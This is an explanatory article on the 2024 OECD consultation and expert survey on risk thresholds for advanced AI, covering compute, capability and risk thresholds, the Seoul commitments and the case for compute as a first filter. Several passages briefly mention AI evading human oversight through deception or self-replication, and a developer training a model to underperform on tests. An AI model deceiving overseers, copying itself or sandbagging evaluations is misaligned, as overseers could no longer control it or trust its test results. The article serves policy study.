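# The 2024 OECD public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI

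## What thresholds for AI are and why the OECD asked about them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body that advises governments on economic and social policy. Between 26 July and 1 October 2024, it asked the public whether and how governments and companies should set thresholds for advanced AI systems. Forty-five people and organisations responded, and 166 invited experts answered a parallel survey. The white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, August 2025) reports the results of both.

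"Advanced AI" here means highly capable models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A threshold is a point, set in advance, that triggers more scrutiny, more safeguards, or a halt. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is one example. Lawmakers set the figure beforehand, police can check it at the roadside, and a driver above it has to stop driving even if he feels steady. The limit is also a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Lawmakers want to prevent crashes, but police at the roadside can't measure how likely a driver is to hit someone, so they measure alcohol.

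### The types of threshold

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".) A very large computing cluster working at 10^20 operations per second would need a little over a day to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26. Training compute is like alcohol in the driving example because developers can count it and it serves as a proxy for what the finished model will be able to do.

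A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do, usually paired with the safeguards that would be adequate for a model able to do it. If a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, for example, a developer might decide to sell it only after outside testers have tried and failed to get that help out of it. Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners treat the safeguards as part of the threshold, while others mean the capability alone and regard safeguards as the response to crossing it. A dangerous but well-protected model has crossed the threshold only under the second definition.

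A *red line* is a capability that counts as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A few participants in the consultation proposed self-replication, a system's ability to copy itself, as one. The term has no universally accepted definition, and people often use it loosely for any limit they feel strongly about.

A *risk threshold*, in the strict sense, specifies a probability and a severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published a month before the consultation opened, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly set how much risk is too much. For drivers, the equivalent would be a maximum permitted chance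 of a crash. The police would then have to estimate that chance for each driver, which the alcohol limit lets them avoid.

Finally, a *deployment-based threshold* depends on how people use or release a system, or on how many people it reaches. Many countries set a lower alcohol limit for bus drivers than for other drivers. Similarly, the same model might need extra checks in a hospital but not in a video game, or might need them once it has tens of millions of users.

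The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the call that opened the exercise, used "risk thresholds" for all of these. It described them as values that establish "concrete decision points and operational limits" and so trigger a response. This wording came from *Thresholds*, a glossary entry by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about computer security in general. The call added that such values could involve technical factors such as error rates and scale, as well as human values such as social or legal norms. Its second question was about "AI risk thresholds based on compute power", which is a contradiction on the strict definition because a number of operations is neither a probability nor a severity.

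The invited experts received a list of definitions with their questionnaire that distinguished risk thresholds, capability thresholds, compute thresholds and red lines. Members of the public had only the call's broad usage to go on. This difference matters when comparing the two exercises, because the phrase "risk thresholds" alone does not show which kind a consultation participant was praising or rejecting.

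### What governments and companies promised at Seoul

The question was pressing in July 2024 because governments had just set themselves a deadline. The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea had hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May, the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a joint statement there. The signatories included all the G7 countries, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

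Official accounts made the statement sound firmer than it was. The UK government's press release closing the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Two months later, the OECD's call said 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting" them. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more tentative. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and they state an "ambition" to develop proposals for consideration before the next summit, in France. So no government bound itself to set a threshold, and the target date was for proposals. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees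 further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, expected the French summit in early 2025, and it took place in Paris that February. The consultation closed on 1 October, which left about four months to turn the answers into something ministers could discuss.

The statement is more specific about what the ministers feared, naming two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is meaningful help to non-state groups in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, whether by bypassing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without human permission. Both could be capability thresholds, but neither is a strict red line, because the ministers were concerned with such capabilities "without appropriate mitigations". The statement also lists factors a risk assessment might consider: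 capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable uses and misuses, the setting in which a model operates, and its reach. Training compute is not on the list, although two of the signatories, the EU and the United States, had by then made rules based on it.

The day before, sixteen companies had separately signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from North America, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the commitments, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It explains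 how it arrived at them and gives examples of intolerable situations. It then checks how close its models are to the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues developing or deploying it only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

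The companies had until the French summit to publish frameworks putting this into practice. They could base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place, the setting of deployment or other relevant factors, provided that somebody could assess whether a model had breached them. That left almost every choice open, including the choice between the types described above. Few had much to build on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could find only three developers in 2024 with detailed public commitments of this kind, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them. (By December 2025 there were enough for *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) to grade those of twelve developers.)

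### The compute figures already on paper

While companies were still working out what to measure, the EU and the United States had each set a threshold for the number of computing operations. The thresholds differed by a factor of ten and served different purposes.

The European figure is 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Act classes models with such capabilities as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties for their providers. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article did not yet apply in July 2024, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* gives its start date as 2 August 2025.

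President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published on 1 November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), set the American threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above that threshold had to report to the federal government on their training activities and the security around them, on who held the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) and how the holders protected them, and on the results of tests in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. The order did not class these models as risky or require developers to withhold them. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which suggests that its drafters did not consider the same amount of compute equally worrying in every field. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per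 second also had to report the clusters' existence and location. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

A model between the two figures would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would not trigger the general reporting requirement in the United States. In its call, the OECD mentioned both figures and a draft California bill with similar aims, but did not say which figure it preferred.

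### Who was asking

The OECD cannot make these rules itself. It works through committees of national delegates, supported by a secretariat that supplies analysis, and had 38 member countries when its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) appeared. Its influence on AI policy comes mainly from the OECD AI Principles, which the note calls the first intergovernmental standards on AI, and from research that governments may use or ignore. An OECD threshold would bind a developer only if a government wrote it into law. This lack of regulatory power was an advantage in running a consultation, because the OECD had no regulation of its own to defend.

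The OECD Secretariat issued the call on behalf of the three co-chairs of the Expert Group on AI Futures, which was announced in July 2023 to look at medium- and long-term developments. The co-chairs were Francesca Rossi, an IBM Fellow who leads the company's work on AI ethics; Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence; and Michael Schönstein, then head of general digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery. IBM had signed the company commitments at Seoul and Germany the ministerial statement, so two of the three worked for organisations that had pledges to fulfil. The group belongs to a wider network that advises the OECD "in an informal capacity", and the call carried a disclaimer that its opinions did not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member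 countries.

The idea came out of the group's fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. The group had more than 65 members by then and was looking for topics for its second year. According to the OECD's (2024) summary of the meeting, the co-chairs and Secretariat suggested risk thresholds as one possible topic, and some members asked for work on the "approaches, opportunities, and limitations" involved. The call uses almost the same phrase. Another member wanted to survey experts outside the group, especially in academia and civil society, because governments and international bodies already consult the private sector regularly.

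### The doubts in the call itself

The call was broadly favourable to thresholds ("Risk thresholds can help", it told readers early on), but it put two objections on record.

One criticism was that compute figures might be "somewhat arbitrary" and so have unintended consequences. The summary of the June meeting attributes this criticism to outside experts and omits the "somewhat". Every threshold is arbitrary in one sense. A driver just under the alcohol limit is hardly safer than one just over it, but the law has to set the limit somewhere. The criticism is stronger if nobody can show that risk changes much near the chosen figure, and the tenfold gap between the EU and US figures suggests that neither had strong evidence behind it. The drafters seem to have known this. The US figure applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better, and the AI Act requires the Commission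 to amend its figure when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The call likewise suggested that compute might be a temporary proxy until someone could identify and measure more specific capability thresholds.

The other objection concerned the companies' commitments, which the call described as useful but "not enforceable" and, in some people's view, insufficient to prevent a very negative impact. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They include no penalty for a company that changes its mind. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report prepared for Seoul, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures"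 (quoted in Tech Monitor, 2024).

The two objections apply to different kinds of threshold. Those in laws and executive orders measured the computation used to train a model, which is only an indirect indicator of harm. Thresholds tied more closely to harm relied on voluntary commitments by the companies they were supposed to restrain. In July 2024, governments had no working example of a threshold that was both enforceable and closely tied to harm.

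## How the consultation was run and who answered

The OECD posted six open-ended questions on its OECD.AI website for the public to answer. It also sent a much longer questionnaire to invited experts.

### The six questions

In order, and in slightly simpler words, the OECD asked:

1. *Which publications or other resources on AI risk thresholds have you found useful?* This was a request for a reading list. Much of the writing on the subject was only months old, and the organisers could easily have missed some of it.
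2. *How appropriate are thresholds based on computing power for reducing the risks of advanced AI?* Compute was the only type of threshold to get a question of its own, probably because the EU and the United States had already written it into their rules.
3. *How valuable would other types of threshold be, and which ones?* Here participants could propose capabilities, harms, uses or anything else.
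4. *How can governments or companies identify specific thresholds and measure real systems against them?* This question covers two problems. For drivers, one would be deciding how much alcohol is too much, and the other would be building a breathalyser.
5. *What requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold?* Answers could range from a report to the authorities to a complete halt.
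6. *What else should the OECD and its partners keep in mind?* This was a catch-all, and the most natural place for an objection from anyone who disliked the whole idea.

### Ten weeks of comments

The consultation opened on 26 July 2024. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, recorded the original deadline as 10 September, which gave people about six and a half weeks to respond. The OECD later extended the deadline to 1 October, giving them nearly ten weeks in total.

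The consultation was essentially a comment section on an OECD web page, *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024). The organisers invited people to write their thoughts below the questions and encouraged them to discuss each other's. Schuett and colleagues explain that participants had to log in with an account such as Google, Microsoft or Apple, or sign up with Disqus, a service that hosts comments for websites. The OECD publicised the consultation through a blog post, by email and on LinkedIn.

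The format made it easy for a private individual with an hour to spare to take part. It was probably less inviting for a ministry or a large company, where several people usually have to approve a formal position before it is published. The answers were also not independent, because someone who responded in late September could read the earlier comments and repeat their points or references.

The Expert Group on AI Futures discussed the thresholds survey on 14 November 2024, according to the OECD summary of that meeting. The OECD also organised a panel on setting thresholds with the UK AI Safety Institute. Eunseo Choi, who co-wrote the white paper, lists the panel next to the consultation in *Projects*. The white paper came out in August 2025, ten months after the consultation closed and six months after the Paris summit, so ministers at the summit could not have read the published results.

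### Who took part

One of the 45 participants answered anonymously by email. Schuett and colleagues list the participants' names in an appendix, but not their employers, countries or professions. The list has 47 entries rather than 45. Forty-five give some kind of name, and the other two are "Anon1" and "Anon2". The total of 45 may include only the named entries, although the text counts an anonymous participant among the 45.

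The best-known name is Yoshua Bengio's. He also took the expert survey, where respondents could state an affiliation, and he gave the University of Montreal and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. At least three other people did both. Lennart Heim, who has written in favour of a limited role for compute thresholds, gave RAND, an American research organisation. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre, and Tom David gave an organisation called PRISM. (The white paper's text puts the number who did both at three, but the two public lists share these four names.)

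Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, and Tereza Zoumpalova also took part in the consultation. Zoumpalova later co-wrote *AI red lines* (2025) for The Future Society, a policy organisation.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is the only organisation that appears under its own name. It responds to consultations by governments and international bodies, and campaigns for causes such as a ban on facial surveillance. In 2021 it commented on the OECD's classification of AI systems. Its list of statements includes comments to the OECD on "AI Risks" dated 1 October 2024, the day the consultation closed, which are probably its response.

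Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the co-chairs behind the call, also took part, so the 45 participants were not all outsiders. This is not improper in an open call.

Many of the remaining participants seem to have been private individuals. Two entries, "Geetika" and "Matteo", are first names only, and a third, "Herp Derpingson", is presumably a pseudonym. Without affiliations, the list doesn't show what share of the participants worked in industry, universities or government.

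The list of respondents does not name any government, any company that develops frontier models, or any organisation based outside the West. Their employees may have answered as individuals, as Rossi did, and a person's name does not reliably show where they live. Even so, the bodies that would have to write thresholds into law, and most of those that would have to obey them, did not use the consultation to state an official position. Governments had less need to, since OECD member countries already work through its committees.

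### One submission in full

ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology businesses inside and outside OECD countries, published its submission on its website as a letter titled *Comments to the OECD's public consultation on AI risk thresholds*. Brian Scarpelli, the association's senior global policy counsel, and Kedharnath Sankararaman, a policy associate, signed the letter.

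In their one-page letter, Scarpelli and Sankararaman express general support for "responsible and pro-innovation governance" of advanced AI and urge the OECD to align its work with two of the association's own documents. One sets out the association's AI policy principles. The other proposes how the developers, distributors, deployers and users of medical AI should share responsibility for safety, ethical use and fairness. The two signatories do not comment on compute, capabilities or any other kind of threshold. They answer none of the six questions directly, though the two documents could count as a reply to the request for useful publications.

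Both signatories are listed separately as participants. If they submitted only the letter, two of the 47 entries represent a single page that takes no position on thresholds. Other participants clearly wrote much more, since the white paper quotes their detailed arguments about compute, but the count of 47 gives every participant the same weight.

### What "N = 25" means

Two policy analysts labelled the comments so that the views in them could be counted. They identified the main topics (such as the benefits and limits of compute thresholds, the alternatives, and government oversight once a system exceeds a threshold) and drafted a manual of labels. Each analyst then labelled the comments separately. A comment could carry several labels within a topic, except on the question of how compute thresholds relate to other types of threshold, where it could carry only one. Afterwards the analysts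 merged similar labels, applied the final list, checked how far they agreed and settled the remaining differences. Schuett and colleagues do not report how often the two analysts disagreed.

The numbers in the white paper are counts of participants who made a given point. For example, 25 participants argued that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. One participant could count toward more than one total. If someone wrote that compute is easy to measure but a poor indicator of harm, the analysts could label the comment once for the advantage and once for the drawback.

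"N = 25" means that 25 of the 45 participants raised the point about proxies. The consultation did not ask participants whether they agreed with it, so the other 20 did not necessarily disagree. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, not thought of it, or skipped the question. Similarly, only one participant brought up interactions between several AI systems, but this doesn't mean that the other 44 considered them unimportant.

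However, raising a point takes more effort than ticking a box beside one. When more than half of the participants make the same criticism in their own words, it is clearly prominent in the debate, even if some of them took it from the comments above theirs.

On one topic, each comment could have only one label, which makes its counts the closest thing to a vote. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other types of threshold, three considered them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them. That makes 33 people, so about a dozen of the 45 participants seem to have taken no clear position.

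The white paper also quotes some of the answers, which the team chose to illustrate its themes. It doesn't name the respondents it quotes, so readers can't tell whether a quotation came from an AI researcher such as Yoshua Bengio or from someone using an apparent pseudonym, such as "Herp Derpingson".

### The expert survey

The parallel survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, overlapping with about the last two weeks of the consultation. The team invited 379 people by email and extended the deadline three times to get more responses. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD.AI Network of Experts, an informal group from government, business, universities and civil society. The other 111 were widely cited AI researchers from outside the network, with a median of 2,250 citations.

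Of the people invited, 166 (43.8%) took part, and 116 completed the questionnaire. It consisted of 98 statements, such as "thresholds should be easy to communicate", grouped under 13 questions. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (-2) to strongly agree (2), or chose "I don't know". Every question was optional, and respondents could add comments.

Schuett and colleagues report the average rating of each statement as its mean agreement, or M. If everyone chose "somewhat agree", M would be 1. The statement that training compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks scored 1.20, so average agreement was slightly stronger than that. An M near zero is harder to interpret because it can come from respondents who don't much care or from opposing ratings that cancel out.

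About 160 people rated the statements in the first question, on the qualities that thresholds should have, but only about 113 rated those in the last, on how thresholds should change as AI improves. The results on later topics, including who should check whether a system has exceeded a threshold, therefore come from fewer, and perhaps more committed, respondents.

More is known about the survey's respondents than about the consultation's. The survey's published percentages are consistent with a base of 116, the number of people who finished it. Academia, the public sector, the private sector and civil society each accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of respondents. About 65% were men and 27% women, and the rest preferred not to say. Two thirds lived in four countries: the United States (31%), the United Kingdom (16%), France (14%) and Canada (5%). The private-sector share of 21.6%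 is about 25 people, a small group for the white paper's comparison of their answers with everyone else's.

The respondents who agreed to be named include staff of Microsoft, Google and IBM, an official of Greece's Ministry of Digital Governance, a member of the UK House of Lords and the chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law. The survey therefore reached some of the companies and public bodies that did not appear in the consultation under their own names. The team invited outside researchers from institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody on the public list gave any of those three as an affiliation, but two thirds of the respondents did not agree to be listed, and some of them may have worked at those companies.

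The team paired the two exercises because each could make up for a weakness in the other. A fixed list of statements produces comparable answers, but it limits respondents to its drafters' ideas. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their statements "inevitably reflected certain viewpoints and potential blind spots", and they wanted the consultation to bring in ideas they had missed. Three analysts later combined the written comments from both exercises. They kept a comment under a theme only if at least two of them considered it relevant.

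The same team analysed the consultation and the survey, and at least four people took part in both. Any agreement between their results is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### The papers people cited, and who wrote them

Asked for useful resources, participants recommended 79, including 37 academic papers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, was mentioned most often, with 11 mentions. It argues that regulators should explore risk thresholds, but that companies should for now base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. *Training compute thresholds*, in which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter, had eight mentions, and Sara Hooker's *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* had seven. The EU AI Act and a NIST risk management framework had five each.

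All three papers had appeared between May and July 2024, which suggests how young the field was. It was also small. Jonas Schuett co-wrote the paper with 11 mentions and then led the white paper that reports them. Heim and Hooker answered the consultation. Heim also answered the survey, as did Markus Anderljung, the third author of *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In their acknowledgements, Schuett and colleagues thank Heim, Koessler, Anderljung, Bengio and Stuart Russell for feedback, suggestions and support. Their account of how they prepared the questionnaire describes the two most cited papers as policy papers drafted by partners.

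Some overlap is hard to avoid when few people have written on a subject, and the organisers had good reason to consult those who had. Participants also recommended other work, with a sharp critique of compute thresholds coming third. But the 11 mentions are not an independent endorsement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also strongly influenced the survey itself. Schuett and colleagues cite it for four of the seven terms they define, including "threshold". Experts who agreed with statements built on those definitions were working within a framework that the survey's lead author had helped to create.

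### Limits of the two exercises

The 45 participants in the consultation selected themselves. They had to hear about it, care about it and be willing to comment in public, so their answers show what interested people argued and can't be used to estimate what the public thinks. The survey team chose whom to invite, but everyone it invited already worked on AI or AI policy, and more than half did not take part. Both groups were small, so the survey team used only descriptive statistics and called its results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

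A few more of the counts in the white paper don't add up. It gives a total of 166 people, but the 116 who completed the survey and the 55 who did not add up to 171. It also gives a total of 79 recommended resources, but the five categories add up to 78. These errors are too small to change any finding, but they are a good reason not to read much into a difference of one or two people.

Unclear language was a more serious problem. The experts' list of definitions did not settle what the terms meant, because people in the field use them differently. OpenAI, for example, has used "risk thresholds" in its safety framework for what others call capability thresholds. Some of the survey's statements were ambiguous too. Respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (M = 1.47), which normally suggests something built to withstand change, but the questionnaire defined it as periodically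 updated, which is nearly the opposite. Some respondents may have taken "enforceable" (M = 1.46) to mean a quality of the threshold itself, and others to mean the legal powers a government would need.

Several respondents criticized the survey's focus on individual models, which they felt left little room for risks from larger systems or from interactions between systems. A few thought the survey was based on the assumption that more capable AI is always more dangerous. Four thought the format was unsuitable for diverse views because it restricted anyone who rejected the assumptions behind the statements.

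Schuett and colleagues concede that they never asked the experts directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing AI, or for which problems, and that their survey's 98 statements about how to design thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The consultation had a milder version of the same problem. Its second question allowed people to reject compute thresholds, but its fourth and fifth asked how to set thresholds and what should happen when one is exceeded, as if thresholds were already agreed on. Some participants questioned the whole approach anyway, because it is hard to measure what thresholds are supposed to limit, but there is no way to know how many more would have done so if the OECD had asked.

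## The case for training compute as a first filter

Of the 33 consultation participants who took a clear position on compute thresholds, 26 wanted to combine them with other types of threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the most detailed case for combining training compute with closer tests. It argues that compute should determine which models to examine, and that the tests should then determine what safeguards those models need. British police use breath tests in much the same way. The roadside test determines who goes to the station, where a more accurate machine provides the evidence for a prosecution.

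The 26 participants did not all endorse this exact arrangement. Someone who wanted compute thresholds to "complement" others might have meant a first filter or one factor among several in an overall judgement, and the white paper's label covers both.

### Why screen first and test later

Heim and Koessler start from a trade-off. A regulator wants a metric that is easy to measure, so that developers know whether a rule applies to them. It also wants one that tracks risk closely, so that the burden falls on the right models. They rated eleven candidates on these and other qualities and found none that was best at everything. Four of the eleven show the problem:

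| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tests of model capabilities | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

These ratings are the two authors' own judgements, which they call a "first-pass ranking". Compute's advantage is that a developer can work it out easily before there is a model to test or users to count, though it does not rank highest for tracking risk.

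They propose using crude metrics only to justify obligations that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator or running some tests, and requiring better metrics for costly or irreversible ones. A model that crosses a compute threshold should therefore undergo evaluations and a risk assessment. The results, measured against capability thresholds, should determine which safeguards it needs.

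Heim and Koessler make one exception, for precautions that have to be in place during training, before anyone can test the finished model, such as protecting its weights from theft. They would let a compute threshold trigger these precautions, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

Other regulators already screen this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, without presuming that platforms of that size are harmful.

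Heim and Koessler thought that both compute rules adopted by 2024 mostly fitted this design. The US order required only reports. The EU's AI Act imposes more duties, but it lets a developer argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, so a mistaken classification can be corrected. Heim and Koessler also wanted most AI rules to ignore compute, since a biased hiring tool or a breach of copyright is a problem however little compute was used.

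### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows how many parameters (weights) a language model has and how many tokens (words and fragments of words) are in its training text can estimate its training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses what it calls the standard approximation, which is six times the product of these two numbers.

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

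The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The computer first processes the token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. Running a finished model skips the backward step, which is why *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, uses a multiplier of six for training and two for use.

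Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, three days before the consultation opened, and published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also gives 3.8 × 10^25. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. These matches show that an outsider can reproduce a developer's figure with simple arithmetic, but they don't independently prove that the formula is accurate, because the developers may have used it themselves.

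A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so only the active ones count toward its training compute. If the number of parameters is secret, compute can instead be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 5,300 of them for ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations, and more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

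In 2024 there was no standard way to measure training compute, and one disagreement was over whether to count training done after the main run (pre-training). Developers use this later training to refine a model, for example to make it follow instructions. An explanatory recital in the AI Act counts it towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because it usually adds only about 1% to the total, other companies often do the refining, and recounting after every refinement would be a nuisance. But they acknowledge that refinements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold, perhaps by setting it ten times lower, instead of counting the later compute for each model.

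### Why compute predicts performance

An operation count would be useless for this purpose if it had nothing to do with what a model can do. The main reason to think it does is a set of findings called scaling laws. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers call the size of their errors the loss. When researchers train a series of models in the same way but at different sizes, the loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters and data increase. One widely used version, the Chinchilla scaling law, has this form:

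loss = A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β + E

A, B, α, β and E are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second as the training text gets longer. E is the error that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Adding parameters or tokens requires more operations, so a developer who uses additional compute sensibly can expect a lower loss, though each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

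Meta relied on this regularity when it planned its largest model. Its researchers fitted scaling laws to small training runs of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, then extrapolated to a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the largest run. The extrapolation suggested a model with 402 billion parameters, and they built one with 405 billion.

Regulators care about abilities, though, and a lower loss is only an indirect sign of them. Meta's published scores for three sizes of Llama 3.1 give some idea of the connection. The compute figures for the two smaller models come from applying the formula above to the roughly 15 trillion tokens in Meta's training data.

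| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 51.9% | 32.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 68.0% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.8% | 51.1% | 89.0% |

The model trained with more compute does better every time, but the gains are uneven. On the science questions, the first increase in compute (about ninefold) raised the score by 14 percentage points, and the second (about sixfold) raised it by four. Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training, which probably narrowed the gaps. All three models come from one developer using one general method, so the relationship between compute and performance should be at its strongest here. Heim and Koessler make their claim for a given architecture and training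 algorithm, and it is weaker across developers whose methods differ.

Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. A capability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and the harm it does depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but they think it is good enough for choosing which models to test.

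### The advantages participants named

The advantage participants cited most often was timing. Nineteen argued that compute, as a proxy for capability, makes it possible to assess a system before its development and deployment. A regulator could learn of a large training run months before the model exists. Developers would already have an estimate of the compute, because they plan a run before committing thousands of chips and millions of dollars to it. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and by then someone may already have stolen it.

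Twelve participants said that compute thresholds are quantifiable, three called them simple, and three called them objective. One described compute as a "strong, first-line regulatory policy lever". These points all rest on the fact that two people who count the operations in the same training run should get roughly the same answer. They are much less likely to agree if they have to judge how dangerous the model is.

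Six respondents called compute thresholds enforceable. Heim and Koessler argue that they are harder to evade than limits on test scores. A developer could stay below a test-score limit by training its model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability. To stay below a compute threshold, it has to use less compute, which produces a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Better methods let developers achieve more with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary technical progress, which regulators can deal with by revising the threshold.

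Three participants said that outsiders can verify compute. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model or its training data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no independent technical mechanism is yet in place to confirm that developers' reported compute figures are accurate, or that they have disclosed every relevant training run.

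One participant described compute thresholds as equitable, and another suggested that they let policymakers concentrate on well-resourced developers. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million, and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million. They assume a low rental price for chips and leave out staff and experiments, so the actual cost would be higher. A company that can pay this much can probably afford some safety tests, while most university groups and start-ups would never come near the threshold. This protection for smaller developers weakens over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years.

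All these counts are lower than the number of participants who called compute an imperfect proxy for risk (25), but some of those 25 may have been supporters of a compute filter explaining its limits. To illustrate the criticism, Schuett and colleagues quote a respondent who wrote that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. The same sentence appears in the summary of Heim and Koessler's paper, as part of their case for using compute as a filter. This does not identify the respondent, as anybody could have copied the sentence. At least some overlap between critics and supporters is likely, because 26 participants favoured a combination and only four were strongly opposed.

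The three respondents who considered compute sufficient alone, and more objective than the alternatives, made a much bolder claim. On their view, the amount of training compute would have to determine both whether anyone examines a model and what happens to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a later white paper that was not part of the consultation, also gives compute a larger role, as the trigger in a system for pausing AI development. It describes compute as objective and useful for early intervention, but it too treats compute as a "primary trigger" that regulators should consider together with other factors.

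### Where to put the line

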